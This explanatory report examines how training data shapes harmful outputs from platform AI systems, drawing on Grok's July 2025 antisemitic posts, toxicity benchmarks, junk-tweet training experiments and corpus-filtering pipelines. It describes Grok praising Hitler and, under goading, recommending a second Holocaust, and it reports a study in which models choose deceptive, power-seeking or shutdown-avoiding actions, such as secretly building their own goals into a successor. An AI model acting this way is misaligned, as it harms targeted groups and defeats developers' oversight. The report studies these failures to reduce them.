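# Using diverse, high-quality training data to reduce harmful outputs from platform AI systems

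## Platform AI systems, their training data and harmful outputs

A platform AI system is an AI system that an online service runs for its users. The four main kinds are chatbots, which answer questions; image generators, which draw what a user describes; moderation classifiers, which decide which posts break the rules; and feed-ranking models, which choose the order in which people see posts. A harmful output is anything such a system produces, labels or shows that injures people, such as abuse, dangerous instructions, a sexual image of a real person, or the unfair removal of somebody's post. All four kinds learn from a training corpus, the body of text, images or records on which developers train a model, so developers can try to reduce harmful outputs by changing the corpus. How much that achieves depends on how much of the harm comes from the data, which is hard to establish even when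 an incident is public and well documented.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, traced the exchange that drew most attention. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok responded to the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that neo-Nazi accounts goaded the chatbot into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI suspended Grok's text replies the same day.

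The posts could have resulted from the training data, xAI's instructions to the model, users' requests, or the lack of a guardrail (a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers while a system is in use). There is some evidence for each explanation.

xAI blamed the instructions. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, describes a code update on the night of 7 July that brought a set of outdated lines back into use for 16 hours. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to take up whatever hostility was already in the thread. NPR had pointed a few days earlier to a different line, about not shying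 away from "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI had added over the preceding weekend and then withdrew. That line is not among the three xAI later named.

Grok's output also depended on its users and guardrails. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that the earlier check was weak or absent. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models are first trained on unfiltered online text and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute similarly told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from X posts.

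xAI went further than its evidence allows when it called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. By its own description, the company varied the instruction lines and watched what Grok did. That is good evidence that the lines mattered. It is no evidence about the training data, because the model stayed the same throughout. The informative experiment would give the same lines to a model with a different corpus, and xAI's statement mentions none. The most plausible reading is that the causes worked together: the instructions told Grok to match the thread, and the corpus had taught it how such threads go on.

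A few days later, the successor model, Grok 4, repeated the viral "MechaHitler" meme when users asked for its surname. xAI explained, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded, that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme. Because the text came from a live search, cleaning the training data would not have removed it.

### What each kind of system learns from

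A chatbot learns mostly from web text. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), lists scientific text, legal documents, source code, X posts, users' conversations, material from contractors and text generated by the company's earlier models.

An image generator learns which visual features go with which words from pictures paired with captions. Developers start with very large collections of these pairs and discard much of them. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset, keeps 103.8 million of an initial 2.9 billion image-text pairs, or less than 4%. *Lens* (2026), a text-to-image model, uses about 800 million images after filtering.

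Moderation classifiers need labelled examples, each pairing a post or chatbot exchange with a judgement about whether it breaks a given rule. These judgements are expensive, which limits the size of the datasets. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) combines four public moderation datasets into 299,414 pairs, each matching a piece of content with a category such as threats or privacy violations. Not all of the labels come from people. In the portion from AEGIS 2.0, one of the four datasets, human annotation accounts for 109,896 rows (about 43%), a jury of language models for 80,008, and synthetic refusals for 66,088.

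Feed-ranking models learn from engagement logs, the records of what users clicked, liked, shared or watched to the end. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *UniFormer*, describe such a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese platform for short videos. Platforms of this kind predict whether a user will click on a video, like it, share it, comment on it or watch it to the end, and the predictions determine which videos people see. Nobody has to label the logs, since the user's action is the label. X (2026) documents how its own ranker uses them. For each candidate post the model predicts the probability of 15 actions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report, and then adds them up:

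score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Harm enters the score mainly through negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports, although a separate filter later removes spam, violence and gore. Suppose, with invented weights, that a reply counts 1 and a report counts −10. A post that draws replies from 20 percent of viewers and reports from 1 percent scores 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. A mild post with replies from 5 percent and no reports scores 0.05 and ranks lower. A real feed's behavior depends on its actual weights, but the example shows how a model can learn its data perfectly and still promote a post that hurts people.

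### Pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of a chatbot's training. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. Training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over all the training text. This sum treats hateful text the same way as any other text, so a model that has seen many hateful threads gets better at continuing them. The result is a base model, which can continue any sort of text but has had no training as an assistant.

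Only rough sizes of training datasets are public. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The form has three size bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Grok 4.5 is in the top band. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared the bands reported for 11 models in July 2026 and found six in the top band and five in the middle one. The top band has no upper limit, so it includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gives a firmer figure of about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images in its technical report for Kimi K2.5.

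The summaries are also vague about content. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found no provider that named the specific websites it crawls. Outsiders therefore have little chance of checking whether a chatbot learned abusive language from a particular forum.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate chosen examples of good answers. People or automated scorers then judge the model's own answers, and developers train it to produce more like those that score well. Openly documented post-training datasets range from thousands to tens of millions of examples, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus, but companies seldom disclose the size of theirs. Grok 4.6, for instance, is Grok 4.5 with additional post-training on data that include anonymised records from the coding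 tool Cursor. SpaceXAI gives a size range for the whole corpus but not for this addition.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. People use it heavily in post-training, and also to adapt a finished model to a narrower job. For example, the filter that removes sexual images from the *Lens* data is a general vision model fine-tuned for that task. Image generators go through similar later stages. *SeFi-Image* (2026) continues training on 9 million selected pairs with better pictures and harder captions.

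The instructions that xAI blamed were part of the system prompt, not any of these stages. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation. It does not change the model's internal numbers, so xAI could change Grok's behaviour overnight and change it back the next day. To undo something a model learned in pretraining, a developer has to retrain the model or give it further training and hope that the old behaviour does not return.

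### What counts as quality

People who build corpora use the word "quality" for at least five properties: accuracy, good writing, educational value, correct labels and absence of harm. A text often has some of these properties but not others. A propaganda essay can be well written but false. Instructions for making a nerve agent can be accurate and, in a sense, educational, but a public chatbot should not pass them on. A post full of slurs is poor material for teaching a chatbot how to talk, but a moderation classifier needs such posts, correctly labeled, in its training data.

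Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, defines good data in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6* as data fit for their intended purpose. The qualities it lists include relevance, comprehensiveness, timeliness and reduced bias. This definition is useful, but it means nobody can call a corpus high-quality without saying what it is for. The newsletter gives the example of Google's AI search, which drew on Reddit posts and recommended adding glue to pizza. Such a joke is harmless on a forum whose readers recognise it, but it fails as cooking advice.

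In practice, "high-quality" often has a narrower meaning. Of the nine cleaning steps behind *Lens*, one removes sexual content. The others deal with broken files, low resolution, poor aesthetics, watermarks, blur, lack of detail, bad exposure and near-duplicates, so "high-quality" there mostly means sharp, well lit and attractive. *SeFi-Image* also scores "captionability", meaning whether someone could describe the picture objectively. Its filter scores political sensitivity, a judgement about acceptable content, alongside sharpness and composition.

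A correct label can also become wrong when the platform changes its policy, even if the post stays the same. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares each new post with a library of past decisions. Twenty senior moderators label the first cases over five rounds, and a random tenth of each round goes through double-blind review. When the platform revises a rule, moderators have to find the affected cases and relabel them.

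### What counts as diversity

A training corpus can be diverse in its topics, languages, speakers, viewpoints or the situations it covers, and diversity in one respect does not guarantee diversity in the others. SpaceXAI describes Grok's corpus as intentionally broad across "topics, geographies, languages, and formats", a list that does not include speakers or viewpoints.

Sheer volume is no substitute. For a test of moderation on the social network Bluesky, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gathers a pool of 844,344 "safe" posts, all of them from 194 verified organisational accounts. That is a lot of text from very few voices, and organisations rarely swear, tease their friends or use slang. A classifier that learned what harmless speech looks like from such a pool alone might well treat ordinary banter as suspect. (The study also collects random posts and posts that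 resemble moderated ones, so its test does not rest on the organisations.)

Selecting training data for quality can reduce its diversity. *MONET* leaves out the non-English part of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web images, on the grounds that its captions are noisy and that translation gives more reliable coverage of other languages. That reasoning may be right for the captions, but the exclusion also removes the images, and translating an English caption into Swahili does not restore the images that Swahili speakers posted.

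In June 2025, weeks before the Hitler posts, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training Grok. The request could be called a search for neglected viewpoints, and the replies that Czopek listed included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions.

### How researchers measure harmful output

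The easiest measure to use is a toxicity score. A classifier rates how abusive a text seems, usually from 0 to 1, and researchers report the average over many outputs or the share above some threshold. The scores are least reliable for hostility that avoids abusive words. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, separates explicit toxicity, such as slurs, from implicit toxicity, which relies on sarcasm, euphemism or shared knowledge. Most of the research it covers deals with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label. A classifier that relies on vocabulary would find almost nothing to flag in Grok's "every damn time", which contains one mild swear word.

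Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that a model carries out. If a model complies with 30 of 200 requests, its rate is 15 percent, and a lower rate is safer. The rate covers only harm that somebody requests. Engadget notes that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting, so a test made up of dangerous requests would have missed them.

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, as when a chatbot will not explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Evaluations should report it alongside attack success rate, since a model that refuses everything has a 0 percent attack success rate but is useless. Over-refusal is hard to measure because someone must first decide which test requests are harmless, and the most informative ones are borderline cases on which sensible people disagree. Moderation classifiers face a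 similar trade-off, between missing abuse and removing legitimate posts.

Human rating is the usual check on all of these, and people catch insinuations that software misses, but they can only judge what they see. In the Bluesky study, raters assessed each post without the surrounding replies, external links or other information from the platform. This keeps the task uniform and affordable. However, a rater who saw only Grok's three words about a surname, without the thread, could reasonably have marked them harmless.

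## How training data lead to harmful outputs

### Learning the frequencies of the corpus

The quantity that pretraining minimises, summed over every token in the corpus, is called the next-token loss:

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss therefore heavily penalizes a model for giving a near-zero probability to something in its corpus, whether a rare chemical name or a slur.

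The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of the replies to neutral posts are insults. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat a reply as a single choice between insulting and not insulting, and let q be the model's probability of an insult. The average loss per reply is

−0.04 log q − 0.96 log(1 − q)

which has its minimum at q = 0.04, where it equals 0.168. A politer model with q = 0.01 has a loss of 0.194 and a ruder one with q = 0.20 has a loss of 0.279, so training pushes both towards 4%.

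Now suppose that 40% of the replies to hostile posts are insults. The same calculation gives a 40% probability of an insult here, because the probability is conditional on the preceding tokens, which include the post. If one post in ten is hostile, insults make up 7.6% of all replies in the corpus, but the model insults 4% of neutral posters and 40% of hostile ones. An evaluator who tries only neutral prompts will find the model fairly polite and miss the higher rate of insults in replies to hostile users.

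Removing half of the insults from training data reduces their share by less than half. If 40 of 100 replies to hostile posts are insults and developers remove 20 of them, insults still make up 20 of the remaining 80 replies, or 25%.

Real models only approximate this ideal. Almost no prompt appears word for word in the corpus, so the model has to generalise from similar passages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a base model as an estimate of the distribution of its training text, and notes that an exact match would take an impractical amount of data. It also proves that such a model will make errors even if every sentence in the corpus is true. The clearest case is facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model can be expected to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. A chatbot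 can therefore make a false and damaging claim about somebody even if its training data contained no such claim. Removing bad text would not prevent this, but adding more good text about the person might.

Developers use post-training to move a chatbot's outputs away from the frequencies in its training corpus. A feed-ranking model also learns frequencies, those of clicks and replies, but the posts it promotes shape the logs it later learns from.

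### Rare outputs on a large platform

If a chatbot sends 10 million replies a day and 0.01% of them are harmful, that is 1,000 harmful replies a day. Better training data that reduced the rate by 90% would still leave 100 a day.

Tests can easily miss a harmful-reply rate of 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 test prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful reply is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. An evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They also found that the risk varies from query to query. Some requests that the model nearly always refuses will produce dangerous instructions if repeated often enough, and a large platform has many users who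 will repeat them. The 30,000 figure also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users send. If users try harder than the testers did to provoke the chatbot, the true rate is higher than the measured one.

### RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often base language models of the time, including GPT-3, produced abusive text. These models lacked the post-training that chatbots now receive. The team took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half, and had each of five models complete the first half 25 times, in up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored the prompts and completions, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

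When given 25 tries at a harmless prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion 48% of the time, and GPT-3 did so 50% of the time. With toxic prompts, the figures were 88% and 87%. The rate for a single completion is much lower. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48% would correspond to about 2.6% per completion. The true average is somewhat higher because some prompts were far riskier than others. For instance, prompts that ended with an opening quotation mark tended to produce toxic completions from all the models.

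More than a third of the 77,000 harmless prompts must have been the openings of sentences that later became toxic. The team drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half of the sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were. The test is therefore good for finding failures, but it is a poor guide to how often a polite user would have met one.

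Gehman and colleagues then scored the corpora's documents with Perspective, which rated 4.3% of those in GPT-2's training corpus as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums, and 2.1% of those in an open imitation of it. GPT-2's corpus held at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. At least 12% of the documents that appeared in both corpora and came from news sites with a reliability rating were from sites of low or mixed reliability.

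### Why audits of finished models cannot settle the cause

Finding toxic text in both a model's training data and its output does not prove that the data caused the output. Audits compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once. GPT-1, trained on books, produced toxic text after 60% of the harmless prompts, compared with 48% for GPT-2, trained on web pages. Gehman and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the high toxicity of the book corpus. They may be right, but books also differ from web pages in subject, style and dialogue. Commercial chatbots are even harder to audit because their corpora are mostly secret and their post-training, system prompts and guardrails also vary.

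A controlled experiment removes these rival explanations. The researcher gives identical models different data, keeps the rest of the training the same, and compares the results:

effect of the data = harmful output after corpus A − harmful output after corpus B

In a small-scale experiment, Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic web documents and another on toxic ones. After harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 fell from 48% to 23% in the first copy and rose to 77% in the second. With no prompt, it fell from 33% to 9% in the first and rose to 93% in the second. Both copies started as the same model, so the documents must account for the difference. The difference may be smaller than it looks, though, because a model can learn to avoid the abusive words that the toxicity classifier Perspective relies on while still producing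 hostile text. The first copy also kept much of its old behaviour, since its chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 was still 59% after toxic prompts.

Such an experiment shows that data can produce harmful output at a given dose, model size and training recipe, but not that the data caused a particular incident. Testing that would require retraining the model involved without the suspect text.

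### Training on junk posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with posts from X. They continued the next-token training of four finished models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Some copies got junk tweets and others got control tweets, in sets of about 1.22 million tokens. Every copy then got the same short post-training on 5,000 examples, because training on raw text makes a chat model worse at following instructions of any kind.

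The team defined junk in two ways. By engagement, junk meant tweets of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control tweets had over 100 tokens and no engagement at all. By content, junk meant things like conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasting, and the controls were accurate or thoughtful tweets. GPT-4o-mini did this second sorting and agreed with human annotators 76% of the time. For each definition the team also mixed the two kinds of tweet to create five doses. Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models, gave these results with junk defined by engagement:

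| Training tweets | Reasoning (ARC-Challenge, % correct) | Long texts (RULER score) | Compliance with harmful requests (AdvBench risk score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

ARC-Challenge consists of grade-school science questions, which the model had to reason through in writing. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine details in a long text. AdvBench is a set of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and the team rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 100, so the last column shows severity, not attack success rate.

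All four models reasoned worse after training on only junk tweets than after training on control tweets. Reasoning also got worse with each increase in the share of junk, which is good evidence that the junk itself does damage. Most of Llama's wrong answers included no reasoning. This fits the next-token account, since short viral tweets never contain step-by-step reasoning, and a model that has just learned to predict them will tend to skip it too. The damage also lasted, with Llama's accuracy still 17 points below its starting level after ten times as much post-training.

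The evidence on safety is weaker. The risk score jumps between the 20% and 50% doses of junk and then stays flat. Control tweets alone raised it from 61.4 to 68.0, so some of the harm comes from the extra training rather than from junk. Xing and colleagues tested this with two more controls. Pure junk raised the score to 88.8, and the same amount of C4, a standard corpus of cleaned web pages, produced about half that rise, to 75.2. Randomly chosen tweets raised it to 83.1. When the team sorted tweets by content, the good ones left the model almost as compliant (83.8) as the junk did (84.4).

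The team also tested length and popularity separately. Training on short tweets gave a risk score of 89.8, against 61.2 for long ones, while popular tweets gave 71.2, against 64.8 for ignored ones. Most plausibly, further training on raw text weakens a chat model's refusals, very short text weakens them much more, and popularity adds comparatively little. Open abuse is unlikely to be the main cause, since the junk tweets had an average toxicity of 0.052, against 0.031 for the controls. A harm filter would therefore have let most of them through.

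Results also varied between models. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5 7B scored nearly the same after training on pure junk (44.4) as after control tweets (43.2). The finding that junk made a model more "psychopathic" on a personality questionnaire comes mainly from Llama, whose score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after control tweets and to 75.7 after junk. Qwen2.5 7B stayed at about 1 throughout. Since harmless control tweets alone raised Llama's score by 37 points, the questionnaire probably doesn't measure a stable trait.

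The models also went through the tweets three times with nothing else mixed in, whereas in ordinary pretraining other text would dilute them. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, made a large difference. After training on only junk tweets, Llama's accuracy on the science questions without written reasoning fell from 47.5% to 41.6% at the usual rate, but only to 46.3% at a tenth of that rate. The results are most relevant to a company that keeps updating a finished chatbot with new posts from its own platform.

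### Text about badly and well behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what the pretraining corpus said about AI. Developers usually tell a chatbot that it is an AI assistant. A base model told this predicts what an AI would do next, based on the films, news stories and research papers in its corpus. If those texts mostly show AI systems deceiving people, deception becomes a likely continuation. Similarly, press coverage of Grok calling itself MechaHitler could teach later models that Grok behaves this way.

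The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a word list to remove most documents about AI, around 9% of the corpus. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's, where it often considers the bad option first and explains why not to take it.

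The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users intend. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can either build in the developers' goals or secretly build in its own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team held back the other 1,503 to test whether the documents would also affect the model's choices in situations they didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns use the 2,671 scenarios that had matching documents, and the final one adds a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

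| Corpus | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Well behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and also reduced them on the held-back questions. All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. This narrowed the gap between the models that had scored 45% and 9% from 36 points to 22.

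The ordinary model made misaligned choices 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. It was also more likely than the other models to choose an option because of its position on the page. The fall to 9% shows that the new documents taught a clear preference, but the 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text had taught a bad one. The model trained without AI text provides better evidence of that, since removing the text reduced misaligned choices to 31%.

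The model with added text about badly behaved AI barely differed from the ordinary model before post-training and, surprisingly, made fewer misaligned choices afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Timing clearly matters, because when the team added bad examples only in the last billion tokens of training, misaligned choices rose to 74%, well above chance, and remained at 46% after post-training. Good examples added only in that final stage, with about a tenth as much added text, reduced misaligned choices to 1% in the base model and 15% after post-training.

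The team wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every matched question, so a sceptic could object that it taught to the test. Testing on held-back questions addresses much of this objection, although those questions come from the same field and have the same form. Fiction about kind and reliable AI companions was much less effective than documents that dealt directly with the dangerous choices. It seems that a model needs training documents that show the particular decision and the reasons for it, and that general goodwill towards AI in the corpus is not enough.

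The added documents lowered the finished models' scores by 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of general ability. Each corpus had only one full training run, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary by chance, and the post-training left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use. The good documents also did not protect the models against the broad misbehaviour that fine-tuning on narrowly unsafe examples can cause.

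A December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* made a claim that the team later withdrew. It reported that ordinary fine-tuning on quiz questions and Python code brought the bad behaviour back in the model trained on ordinary web text and in the one trained with added text about badly behaved AI, but not in the other two. The pattern disappeared when the team repeated the test with about a hundred times as much data.

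The questions mostly concern deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown, which differ from the insults and dangerous instructions that platforms deal with every day. A model that behaves well in one area may not behave well in the other. The last model's misaligned choices rose slightly during post-training, from 9% to 13%, and Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to safety examples that dealt mainly with toxicity and misuse.

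## From web crawl to training corpus

Developers who build a pretraining corpus discard nearly all of the web pages they start with, mostly because the text is useless for training and only rarely because it is harmful. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a count for almost every step in making Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and used 3.15 billion of them, or about 1.2%, in the final mix.

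| Step | Documents removed (billions) | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | | 252.6 |
| Address blocklist | 2.3 | |
| Length rules | 103.4 | |
| Symbol rules | 56.5 | |
| Rules on repetition within a document | 32.1 | |
| Rules on boilerplate lines | 7.1 | |
| English filter | 6.2 | |
| Rules on suspect sentences | 9.3 | 38.7 |
| Exact duplicates | 25.9 | 12.8 |
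| Near-duplicates | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Repeated passages | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| Selection by topic and quality | 6.5 | 3.15 |

The counts are approximate: the removals above the 38.7 billion line only add up if the pool started at about 256 billion.

A web crawl might collect a health forum thread in which a teenager says she has stopped eating. Five people reply kindly and point her to a clinic, and a sixth calls her names and offers a trick for fooling her doctor. Only the sixth reply is harmful, but nearly every step below keeps or drops the whole thread.

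### Crawl, blocklist and text extraction

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Dolma 3 uses 104 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a public archive, collected between 2013 and 2024. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) note in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* that The New York Times and other large publishers now block Common Crawl's crawler, so carefully edited news may make up a smaller share of the later snapshots.

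An address blocklist lets developers drop pages without examining their text. One widely used list, UT1, exists mainly to control internet access in schools. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that it had about 3.7 million entries for adult content. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers still use UT1 to block malware and fake news as well as pornography. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combines a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address.

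For Dolma 3, this step removes less than 1% of documents. It misses anything harmful on a respectable site, including the sixth reply in the forum thread. It can also remove too much. UT1's adult list covers some social networks because their users post adult material. If the health forum were on such a list, this step would remove the five good replies too. Dolma 3's lists also match parts of words, so a list of that kind with "sex" on it would drop pages about Essex.

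Text extraction strips out menus, adverts and page code. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report that Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too much menu text. A model trained on text from a better extraction tool, which they used to build their own open corpus, FineWeb, scored higher than one trained on those files. Extraction can also affect how harmful a page looks. If the tool loses the formatting that marks a quotation, an insult that a forum member quoted to complain about it will look like that member's own.

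### Language and rule-based checks

Dolma 3 uses a language identifier to estimate the probability that each document is in English, and keeps those that score at least 0.65. This removes only 6.2 billion documents, whereas about half of all documents fail the language check in the RefinedWeb pipeline, which runs it early. Presumably the earlier rules in Dolma 3 had already removed most of the non-English pages. The number of documents a filter removes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the order of the steps. Dialect and mixed-language posts also tend to get lower scores, so the filter is more likely to exclude people who write this way.

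Three sets of simple rules, on length, symbols and repetition, remove 192 billion documents, about three quarters of the starting pool. A developer sets limits, such as a minimum number of words or a maximum share of symbols, and software drops any document outside them without assessing its meaning.

To choose such limits for FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse set of web pages, looked for values more common in the worse set, and trained small models to test 16 candidate rules. The three rules they kept removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. One of them drops a document if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. The forum thread could easily be removed under this rule because people on forums write short lines, which is unrelated to the insult or the dangerous advice.

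Standard rules also do badly on technical pages. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested them on the science, code and mathematics web pages selected for the company's Beam model, and found that they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each group, about 1.8 trillion in all. Reflection AI therefore sorts pages by subject first and writes separate rules for each subject. Standard rules can also let tidy nonsense through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reproduced FineWeb's pipeline and found that 3.0% of archived pages from a maze built to trap crawlers passed its filters.

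### Removing duplicates

Two thirds of the 38.7 billion documents that passed the rules were exact copies of others. Software finds these by calculating a hash, a short number derived from the text, for each document. It then keeps one document for each hash.

Near-duplicates, such as the same press release under two different headers, take more work. The Dolma 3 software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and defines the similarity of two documents as

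s = number of runs found in both ÷ number of runs found in either

Nobody can compare every pair among 12.8 billion documents, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns every run into a number, and the software records only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is equal to s. Dolma 3 repeats this with 286 hash functions in 26 groups of 11, and treats two documents as possible duplicates if all 11 numbers match in at least one group. The chance of that is

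1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶

which is about 90% for s = 0.8 but only 9% for s = 0.6. The software then checks the candidates more carefully and keeps the most recently crawled copy.

Removing duplicates affects how often a model encounters a harmful text. Otherwise, a hoax copied onto 10,000 sites would count 10,000 times. But good pages get copied too. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots at once, starting from the newest, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. In one 2013 snapshot, they found that the 10% that remained was worse training material than the text they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. The likely reason is that good pages from 2013 were still online years later, so the software deleted the 2013 copies, but it kept junk that had since vanished because there were no newer copies.

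The FineWeb team then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion. The disadvantage is that a page that stayed online for a decade can appear in FineWeb dozens of times, whether it is an encyclopaedia article or the front page of a hate site. The Dolma 3 team removed duplicates across all snapshots and then deliberately repeated the documents with the best quality scores. This seems the better design if the scores are good.

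### Quality scores and the data mixture

The good examples used to train Dolma 3's quality classifier were instructions with answers, chatbot conversations and explanations from a Reddit forum, and the bad ones were a 30-gigabyte sample of ordinary web text. A high score therefore means roughly that a page resembles a helpful answer.

The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, has a narrower target. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these scores and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Keeping pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on these answered 37% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary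 FineWeb text. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens.

Neither classifier looks for harm, but selecting for quality removes some harmful text anyway. The FineWeb model was generally better than the FineWeb-Edu model at predicting posts from 4chan, Gab and misogynist forums, which suggests that the educational filter had removed much of that kind of writing. (It was also better at predicting tweets in African American English, so abuse was not all that the filter removed.)

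Well-written misinformation can still pass the filter. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of the larger FineWeb-Edu set, which uses a cut-off of 2, for "vaccines cause autism". The top results included several articles debunking the claim, but also one headed "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism".

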